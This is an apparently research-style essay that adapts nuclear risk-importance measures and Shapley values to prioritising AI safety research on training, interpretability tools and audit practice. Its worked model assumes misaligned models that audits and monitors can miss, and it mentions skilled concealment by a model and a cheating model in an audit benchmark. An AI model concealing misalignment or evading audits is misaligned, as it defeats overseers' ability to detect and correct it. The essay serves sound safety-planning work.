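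In *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) found no simple relationship between the importance of single components and the importance of the group they form. They argued that some common measures therefore do not realistically show how sensitive the overall risk is to changes in its inputs. In practice, the analyst has to rerun the model for each group.

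Much risk software sets an event's probability to one instead of solving the tree again with the event marked as having happened. This shortcut fails when the software also uses the rare-event approximation. In the audit model, the approximate risk is px + py, so setting x and y to one gives 0.20. But the harm cannot be more likely than misalignment, which has probability 0.10.

A real loss may also change events outside the group. Borgonovo cites earlier advice that an analyst who models a broken component should check whether staff could recover it, and whether its loss alters common-cause failures or the events that start accidents. The figure of 1.01 for x does not account for people's reactions to a loss. For example, a developer that lost its interpretability tools might run more behavioural tests, which would partly offset the loss.

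### The differential importance measure

Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, proposed a score that does add up. Their differential importance measure (DIM) is the share of a small overall change in risk that comes from one event. If R is the risk and each probability x_s changes by a small amount dx_s, then

DIM_j = (∂R/∂x_j · dx_j) / Σ_s (∂R/∂x_s · dx_s).

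Event j's score is its Birnbaum importance times the change in its probability, divided by the sum of this product over all events. The scores therefore add up to 1, and a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. An analyst who has the individual scores can calculate a group's score without running the model again.

The analyst must specify how large the changes are relative to one another. Borgonovo and Apostolakis offered two standard assumptions: every probability changes by the same amount, or by the same proportion. The last row of this table instead uses the changes that directions T, I and U would cause.

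| Assumed changes | p | x | y | x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Proportional | 0.846 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| As planned for T, I and U | 0.553 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.447 |

Equal changes make sense only if all the inputs have the same units. Borgonovo points out that an analyst cannot use them to compare a frequency per year with a probability. A model that combined the number of training runs per year with the miss rate of an audit would have this problem, which proportional changes avoid.

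Training ranks above the audit pair in all three rows, but this ranking is wrong for the planned changes. Direction T lowers the risk by 0.0198, while I and U together lower it by 0.0800, about four times as much. DIM is additive, and therefore convenient for groups, because it is first-order. It multiplies each change by the present slope and leaves out the interaction term, so it cannot detect complements. Here the interaction term supplies four-fifths of the pair's gain.

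The omission matters little when the changes are small. If research cuts both x and y by a fraction w, the risk falls by 0.018w + 0.081w², and DIM includes only the first term. The second term equals the first at a cut of 22% and exceeds it for larger cuts. DIM therefore works for comparing small adjustments to a working system, which is what nuclear analysts mostly need, but not for comparing research programmes that aim to transform a safeguard.

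Borgonovo later checked which of the older scores have a group version. Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth do, although the latter needs new model runs. Birnbaum importance does not, because it is a partial derivative and so allows only one probability to change. Criticality importance has no group version either, because it is Birnbaum importance times the event's probability, divided by the total risk. For a single event in a fault tree with independent failures, criticality importance equals the removable share, 0.091 for x. Only the removable share extends to groups, because an analyst can always recompute the risk with several events removed but cannot take one partial derivative with respect to all of them.

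*Mean Importance Measures for Groups of Events in Fault Trees* (Haskin, Huang and colleagues, 1994) had already extended the derivative measure to groups, using the group's contribution to the gradient of the top event's frequency. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an extension, and it makes little difference to research planning, since a gradient is first-order too. Borgonovo's appendix offers, with reservations, a more useful substitute, which is the risk when every event in the group happens minus the risk when none does. For x and y this is 0.10, ten times the Birnbaum importance of either event, so the score does reflect the interaction between the two failures.

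Some groups are better scored by the effect of changing a number their members share. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* (2008) concludes that when a change affects several identical components whose common failure rate is uncertain, the analyst should model it as a change to the failure rate itself and score that. Suppose two independent monitors run on the same model and each misses 30% of harmful actions, so that 9% get past both. Research that halves one monitor's miss rate lowers this to 4.5%, while research that improves the underlying model, and so halves both miss rates, lowers it to 2.25%.

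### How nuclear regulators screen components

Nuclear regulators use single-event importance scores to decide which equipment can be given less testing and paperwork, so they have had to deal with the weakness of these scores. If every component in a large group looks unimportant by itself, a plant could relax its care of all of them at once. In an appendix to the first revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that single-event scores can make every element of a system look unimportant even when the system as a whole is highly important.

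The appendix offers two solutions. One is to define a suitable group score, and the other is to choose the cut-offs for single components with the group in mind. The NRC noted that no definition of group importance was widely accepted, and it gave an example of how a plausible one can fail. In a plant with two parallel divisions, cooling can be lost when the power supply to division A fails along with the pump in division B. A score that considered only the total failure of the power supply would miss this case. The NRC advised setting cut-offs on the assumption that every component in the low category changes at the same time.

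US plants can follow the procedure in NEI's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote for a rule that relaxes requirements on equipment of low safety significance. A component is a candidate for the high category if it exceeds any one of three thresholds:

- a total Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.005, summed over all the basic events that describe the component, including common-cause events
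- a risk achievement worth of 2 for any of its own failure events
- a risk achievement worth of 20 for any common-cause event that includes it.

A common-cause event is the failure of several similar components for one reason, such as a shared design fault. Its threshold is higher because it already involves the loss of two or more parallel lines of equipment.

In NEI's example, six basic events involve valve A. Their Fussell-Vesely scores range from 0.00002 to 0.004, all below the threshold of 0.005, but they sum to 0.01082, more than twice the threshold. The valve's own failures have a risk achievement worth of at most 1.7, which is also in the low range. But the event in which valves A, B and C all fail to open has a risk achievement worth of 54, which puts all three valves in the high category. An analyst who looked only at valve A's own failures, one at a time, would have ranked it low.

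NEI also requires plants to categorize whole systems instead of selected components, so that they consider everything a component does in its system. Analysts repeat the scoring with human-error and common-cause probabilities at the high and low ends of their ranges, in case an assumption has hidden a component's importance. If one conservatively modelled hazard, such as internal flooding, dominates the total, they recompute the scores without it.

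In the last step, the analyst tests the whole low category by raising the failure probabilities of all low-ranked components at once, for example by a factor of three to five, and computing the new risk. NEI calls for this test on each system and again on all the systems categorized so far, because the original scores were calculated for components individually, and a change in one component's performance can alter the importance of others. The test is deliberately severe, since NEI considers it extremely unlikely that a whole group would degrade together.

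The plant then compares the increase with the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Under the guide's third revision, the NRC would not normally consider a change that raises the frequency of core damage by more than one in 100,000 per reactor year. If the increase is too large, NEI suggests lowering the Fussell-Vesely threshold, perhaps to 0.0025, and sorting the components again.

The NRC accepted this procedure for trial use in Regulatory Guide 1.201 (2006), with a caution about the joint test. Risk models typically leave out failures that affect several systems through a single cause, so raising the probabilities in the model cannot show what would happen if relaxed maintenance made these failures more likely. NEI had argued that differences in design and operating conditions make such failures negligible. The NRC told plants to rely on monitoring and corrective action instead of that argument.

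The thresholds have a weak foundation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards observed in 2000 that plants used different values and that nobody knew how these choices related to the risk of core damage. New methods still screen by individual contribution. In 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) was answering NRC questions about one such method for pressure-boundary components. Its screening criteria include an individual contribution to core damage frequency below one in a million per year. A hundred components just under that limit could together contribute almost one in 10,000 per year.

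Instead of importance scores, some plants used Top Event Prevention Analysis, which works from success paths, the combinations of working parts that are enough to prevent the harm. In *Applying risk models to formulation of safety cases*, Youngblood compared this method with conventional scoring and described difficulties in interpreting categories based on importance measures. The audit model has two success paths. Either training produces no misaligned model, or the tools and the auditors both succeed. Relying on the audit therefore requires both of its steps, however low each one scores.

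### Testing low-ranked research directions together

A research funder could run a version of NEI's last test on the directions it has decided not to support. The test cannot be copied exactly, because the low-ranked directions in the audit model, I and U, have failure probabilities of 0.90, which cannot be tripled. If the analyst instead cuts the success rates of the tools and the auditors to a third, the risk rises from 0.0990 to 0.0999. This increase of less than 1% would seem to confirm that both directions are unimportant.

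The nuclear test checks whether neglecting equipment that works well would cause harm. Research is often about safeguards that work badly, so the loss from neglecting them is small and the possible gain from improving them is large. The test for research should therefore measure how far the risk falls if all the low-ranked directions succeed. If I and U both succeed, the risk falls by 0.0800, compared with 0.0198 for the top-ranked direction, T. Even if T has already succeeded, I and U lower the risk by a further 0.0640.

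Success in every direction is unlikely, just as simultaneous degradation is unlikely in a power plant, so the calculation needs realistic chances of success. If T, I and U each have an independent 30% chance of success, the expected reduction is 0.0106 from attempting both I and U, compared with 0.0059 from attempting T. Attempting the pair remains better unless each direction's chance of success is below about 6%. This comparison ignores the extra cost of funding two programmes instead of one.

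When the joint gain is large, the analyst next needs to find out which directions produce it. NEI's remedy of lowering the threshold would return I and U to the list, but a funder might then support only one of them and gain 0.0080. Leaving out one direction at a time is more informative. The gain falls from 0.0800 to 0.0080 without I, and the same happens without U, so the two have to stay together. Removing an irrelevant direction would not change the gain. The analyst should recompute the total after each removal, because two substitutes can each look dispensable while the other is present.

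As in a plant, it makes sense to run the test for each safeguard and then for the whole list. A test on the audit alone would find I and U, but a direction that helps both audits and monitoring after release might show its full effect only in the combined test. The NRC's caution also applies here. If the fault tree leaves out a shared cause of failure, such as skilled concealment by a model, a joint test cannot reveal the value of research on that cause.

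### How the choice of groups changes the ranking

Everything so far assumes that the analyst has decided which events to group together. That choice can determine the ranking. In the audit model, the same three directions give these results.

| Grouping | Reduction in risk from each group |
|---|---|
| T, I and U separately | T 0.0198; I 0.0080; U 0.0080 |
| T with I; U alone | T and I 0.0262; U 0.0080 |
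| T with U; I alone | T and U 0.0262; I 0.0080 |
| I with U; T alone | I and U 0.0800; T 0.0198 |

A laboratory that groups its work by method might put I with T because both involve studying a model's internals, and audit practice then ranks last. If the laboratory groups its work by safeguard instead, audit practice belongs to the top group, even though the research and the risk are the same.

*Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2025) gives an example in which the best grouping also depends on the question. The system has two parallel trains and fails only if both fail. Each train has a pump and a valve, and both must work for the train to work. Over a day, each pump fails with probability 0.069 and each valve with probability 0.047. These probabilities give the following group scores.

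| Group | Removable share | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| One pump | 0.59 | 8.8 |
| One valve | 0.39 | 8.8 |
| One train (its pump and valve) | 1 | 8.8 |
| Both pumps | 0.83 | 78 |
| Both valves | 0.62 | 78 |

Grouping the parts by train shows that one perfect train would be enough. Grouping them by type shows that a fault common to all the pumps would be far worse than the loss of a train. In AI oversight, a train is like a complete safeguard, and the pumps are like a component that every safeguard shares, such as the same language model behind two monitors. An analyst who grouped the parts in only one way would miss one of these results.

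Which group ranks higher can also depend on the assumed changes and the method of calculation. Borgonovo split 20 events from a nuclear plant model into odd-numbered and even-numbered groups and computed the DIM of each, inventing event probabilities where the original study gave none. With proportional changes, the odd group led by 0.58 to 0.42. With equal changes, the even group led by 0.51 to 0.49 in an exact calculation, but the odd group led by 0.58 to 0.42 when the inputs came from an approximate calculation.

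If a group of events is divided finely enough, a screen that tests each event separately can discard the whole group. Suppose an analyst divides the auditors' work into ten steps that must all succeed, each failing independently with probability 0.206. The auditors still fail 90% of the time, but perfecting any one step now removes only 0.26% of the risk. A screen that dropped everything with a removable share below 0.5% would discard all ten steps, although perfecting them together would still remove 9.1% of the risk.

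An analyst should fix the groups before computing any scores. Each basic group should represent a decision to fund a research direction, and should contain everything that decision would change, with the planned size of each change. Each safeguard should also have a group containing all the steps it needs, whoever works on them, and there should be a group for each cause that several safeguards share. These groups will overlap, so nobody should add their scores together. The analyst should model directions that compete for the same money at a similar level of detail, since splitting one more finely makes its parts look smaller.

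In an ordinary fault tree, adding an event to a group can never lower the group's removable share, so a programme can score higher just by being defined more broadly. In the audit model, misalignment alone has a share of 1, so any group that includes it also has a share of 1, even if the other members have no effect on the risk.

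## Dividing a joint gain among directions

A group score measures what directions I and U achieve together, but it does not divide the gain between them. Funders may want to divide it so they can report their impact, reward past work or decide what to support next. These purposes require different numbers, but the analyst can calculate them all from one table that lists the reduction in risk for every set of directions that might succeed.

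| Directions that succeed | Remaining risk | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0990 | 0 |
| T | 0.0792 | 0.0198 |
| I | 0.0910 | 0.0080 |
| U | 0.0910 | 0.0080 |
| T and I | 0.0728 | 0.0262 |
| T and U | 0.0728 | 0.0262 |
| I and U | 0.0190 | 0.0800 |
| T, I and U | 0.0152 | 0.0838 |

### First-in and last-in values

A direction's first-in value is the reduction in risk it brings when none of the others has succeeded, and its last-in value is the reduction when all the others have. The last-in value equals the gain from all three directions minus the gain from the other two. For T this is 0.0838 − 0.0800 = 0.0038, and for I it is 0.0838 − 0.0262 = 0.0576.

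The first-in and last-in values rank the directions in opposite orders. T's value falls from 0.0198 first-in to 0.0038 last-in because a good audit would already catch 81% of the misaligned models that better training prevents. The value of direction I rises from 0.0080 to 0.0576 because it complements U, which has the same first-in and last-in values as I.

The first-in values sum to 0.0358, which is 43% of the whole gain of 0.0838, and the last-in values sum to 0.1190, which is 142% of it.

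Last-in value is close to what many charitable funders call counterfactual impact, which Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines as the value of the world with a contributor minus its value without that contributor. Suppose I and U have succeeded, T has not, and a different funder paid for each. Each funder can truthfully report that the risk would be 0.0720 higher without its grant. These two amounts add up to 0.1440, but the risk fell by only 0.0800, because both amounts include the full interaction between I and U.

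Last-in values can leave out a gain entirely when contributions are substitutes. If two laboratories independently build the same interpretability tool, each has a last-in value of zero because the other's tool would have been enough. But if T and U had succeeded and neither laboratory had built the tool, the risk would be 0.0576 higher.

### Total-order importance

Borgonovo derived last-in values from the expansion that splits a change in risk into single effects and interactions. His total-order importance is the sum of an event's own effect and all interactions involving it, divided by the total change in risk. The calculation for direction I follows.

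| Term | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| I alone | 0.0080 |
| I with T | −0.0016 |
| I with U | 0.0640 |
| I with T and U | −0.0128 |
| Sum | 0.0576 |

The sum is I's last-in value, and dividing it by 0.0838 gives a total-order importance of 0.687. The match follows from the form of the expansion, in which every term is a product of changes in probability. If one probability stays at its old value, its change is zero, so every term that contains it disappears and the other terms stay as they were. The terms that disappear are therefore the difference between making all the changes and making all but one. In symbols, if R is the risk, x⁰ the present probabilities and x¹ the probabilities after all the changes, then

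Dᵢ = [R(x¹) − R(x¹ with event i left at x⁰)] / [R(x¹) − R(x⁰)].

This shortcut makes the measure practical for large models. For n events, an analyst needs to run the model only n + 2 times, although the full expansion can have 2ⁿ − 1 terms.

Like last-in values, the scores need not add up to the whole. In the audit model they are 0.045 for T and 0.687 for each of I and U, a total of 1.42. The overlap is greater in Borgonovo's example of a system that fails only when all three components fail. If each failure probability rises by 0.20, the scores are 0.91, 0.95 and 0.40, which sum to 2.27. Each score is the share of the deterioration that engineers would avoid by keeping one component in its original condition. Because the system needs only one working component, keeping any of them sound would avoid much of the same deterioration.

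Reversing the direction of the change also swaps first-in and last-in values. If all three research directions had succeeded and the developer then lost the new tools, the risk would rise by 0.0576, which is I's last-in value. Borgonovo and Smith (2010), in *Total Order Reliability in PSA*, show that an event's removable share equals its total-order importance for a change from a perfect system to the present one. For the reverse change, the removable share is the first-in value of eliminating the event, as a fraction of the present risk. Evidence failures therefore have a removable share of only 0.091, calculated with auditors as they are now, while direction I has a total-order importance of 0.687, calculated as if U succeeds.

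### Groups, and a model of a lunar mission

In the same paper, Borgonovo and Smith extended total-order importance to groups. The analyst makes every planned change except the group's and attributes the shortfall to the group. This counts an interaction between two members once, whereas adding their separate scores counts it twice. In the audit model, leaving out both I and U loses 0.0640 of the 0.0838 gain, so the pair scores 0.764, while their individual scores add up to 1.37.

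Borgonovo and Smith (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, applied the measure to a NASA risk model of a crewed lunar mission. The model covers eight phases, from launch to landing back on Earth, and contains about 150 fault trees. After the software discarded extremely unlikely combinations of failures, 393 basic events remained. Analysts chose how much to change each event's probability based on its uncertainty, and Borgonovo and Smith divided the resulting increase in risk among the events. Finding the individual and total-order effects of all the events took 788 runs and a few seconds on a personal computer.

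Interactions made up more than a tenth of the total effect for 342 of the 393 events. The paper does not name the events, but its figures for three of the most important ones show how much the two kinds of score can differ.

| Basic event | Share of the risk increase from this event alone | Total-order importance |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 0.34% | 34.5% |
| 143 | 0.6% | about 33% |
| 374 | 16.8% | 16.8% |

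Keeping the probability of event 152 from rising would prevent about a third of the increase in risk, compared with about a sixth for event 374. But a manager who ranked events by their individual effects would have put event 374 first.

Grouping the events into 15 systems then made it feasible to calculate every interaction, which took 32,768 runs and about an hour. The largest term was the interaction between systems 2 and 3, and no interaction among three or more systems was significant. System 2 had a total-order importance of about 41% and system 3 about 35%, but both figures include the interaction between them. Protecting both systems would therefore prevent less than 76% of the increase. Protecting either would remove the interaction, so a manager who had protected one would need to recalculate the other's importance before paying to protect it.

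Interactions became relevant in this model once the average change in an event's probability reached about 0.004. This threshold would not apply directly to an AI audit.

### The Shapley value

An analyst can use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, to divide the joint gain without counting any of it twice. It comes from cooperative game theory, in which each coalition of players can secure a certain amount. Here the players are research directions, and the amount is the reduction in risk when the coalition's members succeed.

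Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains the calculation by having the players join one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each player receives whatever its arrival adds, and its value is the average of what it receives across all the orders. For three research directions, the average is over six orders.

| Order of arrival | T adds | I adds | U adds |
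|---|---|---|---|
| T, I, U | 0.0198 | 0.0064 | 0.0576 |
| T, U, I | 0.0198 | 0.0576 | 0.0064 |
| I, T, U | 0.0182 | 0.0080 | 0.0576 |
| U, T, I | 0.0182 | 0.0576 | 0.0080 |
| I, U, T | 0.0038 | 0.0080 | 0.0720 |
| U, I, T | 0.0038 | 0.0720 | 0.0080 |
| Average | 0.0139 | 0.0349 | 0.0349 |

Each row adds up to 0.0838, and so do the averages before rounding. For n directions, if v(S) is the reduction in risk when the directions in set S succeed, direction i receives

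φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of directions in S. The first bracket is the probability that the directions in S, and no others, arrive before i.

The argument for this average is that it satisfies four conditions, or axioms. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists them and notes that no other method of division satisfies all four.

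- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: two directions that would add the same amount in every situation receive equal shares.
- Dummy: a direction that never adds anything receives nothing.
- Linearity: if an analyst adds together the gains from two risk models, each direction's share of the combined gain is the sum of its shares in the two models.

Efficiency rules out the double counting in last-in values. When one direction affects several harms, linearity allows the analyst to divide the gain for each harm separately and then add the shares.

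When the joint gain is expanded into single effects and interactions, the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the directions that take part in it. I and U each receive 0.0320 of the 0.0640 from combining them. T, I and U each bear a third of the three-way loss of 0.0128.

| Measure | T | I | U | Sum | Treatment of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in value | 0.0198 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 | 0.0358 | Leaves them out |
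| Shapley value | 0.0139 | 0.0349 | 0.0349 | 0.0838 | Divides each one equally among its participants |
| Last-in value | 0.0038 | 0.0576 | 0.0576 | 0.1190 | Gives each one in full to every participant |

An equal split is reasonable, but it is a convention. In the model, I and U together produce an extra 0.0640, but nothing shows that half of this came from the tools and half from the auditors.

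### Interaction indices for pairs

Most of I's Shapley value of 0.0349 depends on U, but one cannot tell this from the value alone. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* proposes a finer division that assigns part of the gain to pairs. It was written for machine learning, where researchers want to know which inputs, separately or in combination, led a model to a prediction.

The version for pairs gives each direction its first-in value and divides the rest among the pairs. A pair's interaction is the gain from adding both directions minus the gains from adding each separately. For I and U this is 0.0640 if T has not succeeded and 0.0512 if it has. The index averages the two over random orders of arrival, counting T as present only if it arrives before both I and U. That happens in a third of the orders, so the index is ⅔ × 0.0640 + ⅓ × 0.0512 = 0.0597. The index for T with either I or U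 is −0.0059. The first-in values and the three pair indices add up to 0.0838, apart from rounding.

Because the index measures gains, a positive score indicates complements and a negative score indicates substitutes. This is the reverse of the convention for joint importance. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) illustrates a positive score with latitude and longitude, which give an exact position only together.

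An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, gives equal weight to the cases with and without T. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) credits it to Murofushi and Soneda (1993) and to Grabisch (1997). The index for I and U is 0.0576, which matches I's last-in value only by coincidence. It is the difference between I's Shapley value when U is certain to succeed (0.0648) and when U is certain to fail (0.0072). Adding the index to the Shapley values would overstate the gain, because they already account for all of it.

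Both indices are averages, so they can hide large differences between situations. For T and I the older index is −0.0080, but the overlap between them is 0.0016 while auditors are poor and 0.0144 once U has succeeded. An analyst who knows whether U has succeeded should use the figure for that case.

### How the shares depend on the list of directions

A direction's Shapley value can change when somebody else starts a project. Shapley's example is a market in which a left and a right glove are worth a dollar as a pair and nothing separately. If there is one owner of each kind of glove, each owner's value is 50 cents. If a second person with a right glove arrives, the value falls to about 17 cents for each right-glove owner and rises to about 67 cents for the left-glove owner, although there is still only one pair to sell.

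The same thing happens in the audit model if a second programme sets out to build the same tools as direction I. Splitting direction I in two also changes the shares. For example, a laboratory might list extracting features from a model and labelling them as separate directions, even though the tools need both. In every row of the following table, the work of the three original directions still reduces the risk by 0.0838.

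| List of directions | T | Interpretability tools | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, I and U | 0.0139 | 0.0349 | 0.0349 |
| A second programme duplicates I | 0.0126 | 0.0267 (0.0133 each) | 0.0445 |
| I becomes two essential halves | 0.0153 | 0.0432 (0.0216 each) | 0.0253 |

The duplicate lowers the combined share for interpretability tools and raises U's, because the tools are now easier to replace. Splitting I into two indispensable projects has the opposite effect. A laboratory could gain nearly a quarter more credit by describing its programme this way, and most of that gain would come from the share of the people working on audit practice.

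Shapley found that, in a model of farmers who pool their land and labour, splitting the players into smaller ones does not change the values significantly if each was already small compared with the whole. Research directions on a list of three are not small in this sense, so splitting one could change the values significantly. A funder who plans to use Shapley values should therefore fix the list in advance, as with groups of events.

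### Orders that could not happen

The random order of arrival is just a way to calculate shares, but research often has a real order. Auditors may not be able to learn how to use a new kind of evidence until someone has built the tools that produce it. In that case U cannot succeed before I, so three of the six orders are impossible.

One response is to average over the three possible orders. T's share remains 0.0139, but I's falls to 0.0075 and U's rises to 0.0624. U gets the entire interaction because it always comes after I, even though it could not have succeeded without I.

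Alternatively, the analyst can keep all six orders and assume that U adds nothing until I is present. The shares are then 0.0384 for I, 0.0312 for U and 0.0142 for T. Both methods account for U's dependence on I, but I's share is five times as large under the second. Choosing between them means deciding whether credit should go to the work that makes a gain possible or to the work that completes it.

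### Credit and funding decisions

Sempere argues that Shapley values measure impact better than counterfactual values do. The argument is strong when several funders are still deciding. Suppose that one funder is considering I and another is considering U, that T is not under consideration, and that each funder has another project that would reduce the risk by 0.0500 on its own. Each assumes that the other will go ahead, sees that its direction would then add 0.0720, and funds it instead of the other project. Together they reduce the risk by 0.0800, when their other projects would have reduced it by 0.1000. The Shapley value of I or U in this two-direction case is 0.0400, which is less than 0.0500, so funders who compared Shapley values would correctly choose their other projects. EA Forum's *Shapley values* recommends using them this way, as an adjustment to prevent coordination problems.

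The advice changes if one funder has already spent the money for U and U is sure to succeed. The other funder can then reduce the risk by 0.0720 by supporting I, but by only 0.0500 by supporting the alternative. I's Shapley value is still 0.0400, so a funder who relied on it would wrongly choose the alternative.

Shapley values can also favour work that achieves nothing. If T, I and U are all certain to succeed, funding a duplicate of I has a Shapley value of 0.0133 but leaves the risk unchanged. Funding a separate project that lowers the risk by 0.0050, and that nobody else will support, has a Shapley value of only 0.0050. A funder that maximized its Shapley value would therefore choose the duplicate over the project that lowers the risk.

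The error can be in the opposite direction when nobody else is active. A funder who can afford only one of T, I and U would reduce the risk by 0.0198 with T and by 0.0080 with I. The Shapley values rank I well above T because they include situations in which U has succeeded, which this funder has no reason to expect.

The relevant figure for one more grant is the expected reduction in risk given what others are likely to achieve. If T has no other backer and U has probability q of succeeding, success in I would reduce the risk by 0.0080 + 0.0640q on average, and success in T by 0.0198 − 0.0016q. If the two cost the same and are equally likely to succeed, I becomes the better choice once q exceeds about 18%.

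In this calculation, the first-in value is correct when every other direction is certain to fail, and the last-in value is correct when every other direction is certain to succeed. The Shapley value is correct for a funder who believes that all the other directions have the same chance of success and that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A funder who knows more can do better with its own estimates. For example, if each of the other two directions independently has a 30% chance, success in I is worth 0.0256 on average and success in T is worth 0.0177.

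## Why enabling and foundational work is misvalued

Most of direction I's possible value comes from direction U. This is typical of enabling research, which helps mainly by making other safeguards or research more effective. A safeguard prevents harm directly, as when an audit stops a release or a monitor blocks an action, while a better sparse autoencoder prevents harm only when somebody uses it in an audit, a monitor or a training run.

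Fault trees have no natural place for enabling and foundational work. The audit model favors direction I because it includes a basic event for exactly what the tools do. A theory of how neural networks store information would match no basic event. It could matter only by changing the failure probabilities of events in the tree, perhaps several at once. An analyst who scores basic events one at a time will never score the theory, and a funder may mistake the missing score for a zero.

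### Steps, shared inputs and chains

Enabling research can improve a required step in one safeguard, as direction I does:

> interpretability tools → usable evidence → auditors' finding → halted release

If any link fails, the release goes ahead, so better tools are worth only as much as the later links allow.

Research can also supply an input that several safeguards share:

> a method for reading a model's plans → audits before release, monitoring during use, and investigation of warning signs

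Suppose training produces a dangerous model with probability 0.10, and any of these three safeguards could stop it. If each independently fails half the time, the risk is 0.10 × 0.5³ = 0.0125. A shared method that cuts each failure probability to 0.4 lowers the risk to 0.0064, a reduction of 0.0061. An analyst who counted only the effect on audits would credit the method with a reduction of 0.0025. Adding the three separate effects would give 0.0075, which is too high because more than one safeguard can stop the same model. The sum would be exact if each safeguard protected against a different harm.

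A shared input can also make safeguards fail together. If there is a 5% chance that the method misreads a dangerous model in a way that defeats all three safeguards, the reduction in risk shrinks from 0.0061 to 0.0014. If the chance exceeds about 6.5%, the developer would be safer without the method.

In a chain, research supports other research, which in turn supports a safeguard:

> theory of how networks store information → interpretability tools → audits

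One example is work on superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping patterns. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described research on this problem as laying a foundation for later interpretability work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that sparse autoencoders are designed to separate the overlapping features. In the AuditBench case of the cheating model, this theory had led to tools, but they did not produce a successful audit.

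### When the partner might fail

If direction U succeeds with probability r, success in I is worth 0.0080 + 0.0640r, as in the funding comparison above, and success in T is worth 0.0198 − 0.0016r. Success in I is worth more than success in T once r exceeds about 0.18.

The table adds a theoretical direction, F, which changes no probability in the fault tree. Success in F raises the chance that direction I succeeds by 30 percentage points, say from 10% to 40%, so F is worth 0.30 times as much as I.

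| Chance that U succeeds (r) | Value of T | Value of I | Value of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0198 | 0.0080 | 0.0024 |
| 0.10 | 0.0196 | 0.0144 | 0.0043 |
| 0.30 | 0.0193 | 0.0272 | 0.0082 |
| 0.60 | 0.0188 | 0.0464 | 0.0139 |
| 1 | 0.0182 | 0.0720 | 0.0216 |

An analyst who scores I by itself uses the top row, whatever r really is. If r is 0.30, the analyst gives I less than a third of its true value and wrongly ranks it below T. Enthusiasts for enabling work tend to make the opposite mistake and use the bottom row, as if every partner were sure to succeed. If r is 0.10, that mistake leads a funder to choose I, worth 0.0144, over T, worth 0.0196.

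Assuming that the other directions succeed overstates F's value even more, because F depends on two of them. F is worth more than T only when r exceeds about 0.84. Each further step multiplies the value by another probability, so a theory that is several steps from any safeguard needs either a very large final benefit or a very high chance that the work it depends on succeeds.

These figures apply to research that has succeeded. Before a direction succeeds, its figure must be multiplied by its chance of success. If I is half as likely to succeed as T, the threshold for r rises from 0.18 to 0.47. If I is a quarter as likely, it never overtakes T, even when U is certain to succeed.

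On the other hand, success in I might make U more likely to succeed, because auditors would have better evidence to practise on. Suppose U has a 10% chance of succeeding without the new tools and a 40% chance with them. Success in I is then worth 0.0360. A funder who kept r at 10% would estimate its value at 0.0144 and miss more than half the benefit.

Nobody can estimate r precisely, but a funder often needs to know only whether it is above the 18% threshold. If U has funding, capable staff and auditors who want its results, r is probably above 18%. If nobody is working on audit practice, r may be close to zero, in which case the single score for I is about right.

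### The economics of complementarity

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, modelled the shift from mass production to flexible factories that make many products and respond quickly to the market. These factories adopted new equipment and new forms of organization together. The method doesn't require smooth functions or diminishing returns, so it also suits yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a research direction succeeds.

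Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, define activities as complements if doing more of some raises the return to doing more of the others. In mathematical terms, the payoff f is supermodular: for any two options x and y,

f(x) − f(x ∧ y) ≤ f(x ∨ y) − f(y),

where x ∧ y takes the lower level of each activity and x ∨ y takes the higher. In the audit model, let x be success in I alone and y be success in U alone. Then x ∧ y is success in neither, x ∨ y is success in both, and the condition reads 0.0080 ≤ 0.0720. T and I are substitutes, so they fail the test. The economists' results therefore apply to the pair I and U but not to the whole list of three.

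One of these results is that each change on its own can reduce risk less than another use of the same money, while all the changes together reduce it more. Suppose the money for either I or U could instead reduce the risk by 0.0200 through some other project. Funding I alone then reduces the risk by 0.0120 less than the other project would, and so does funding U alone, but funding both reduces it by 0.0400 more than two such projects would. A funder who considered one change at a time would fund neither, even though funding both is much better.

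Milgrom and Roberts used this reasoning to explain why companies outside Japan often failed when they copied single Japanese management practices, while some that adopted many at about the same time did well. They call their essay interpretive, and it does not test complementarity against other explanations. They also point out that performance can get worse until the last piece of a new system is in place, and that disappointed managers may abandon the change before then. Research funders could make the same mistake, for example by ending an interpretability programme because audits have not improved, when the missing piece is training for the auditors.

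*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product. The title refers to the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If worker i completes a task successfully with probability qᵢ, expected output is proportional to the product q₁q₂…qₙ. The audit's success rate, (1 − x)(1 − y), is this product for two tasks.

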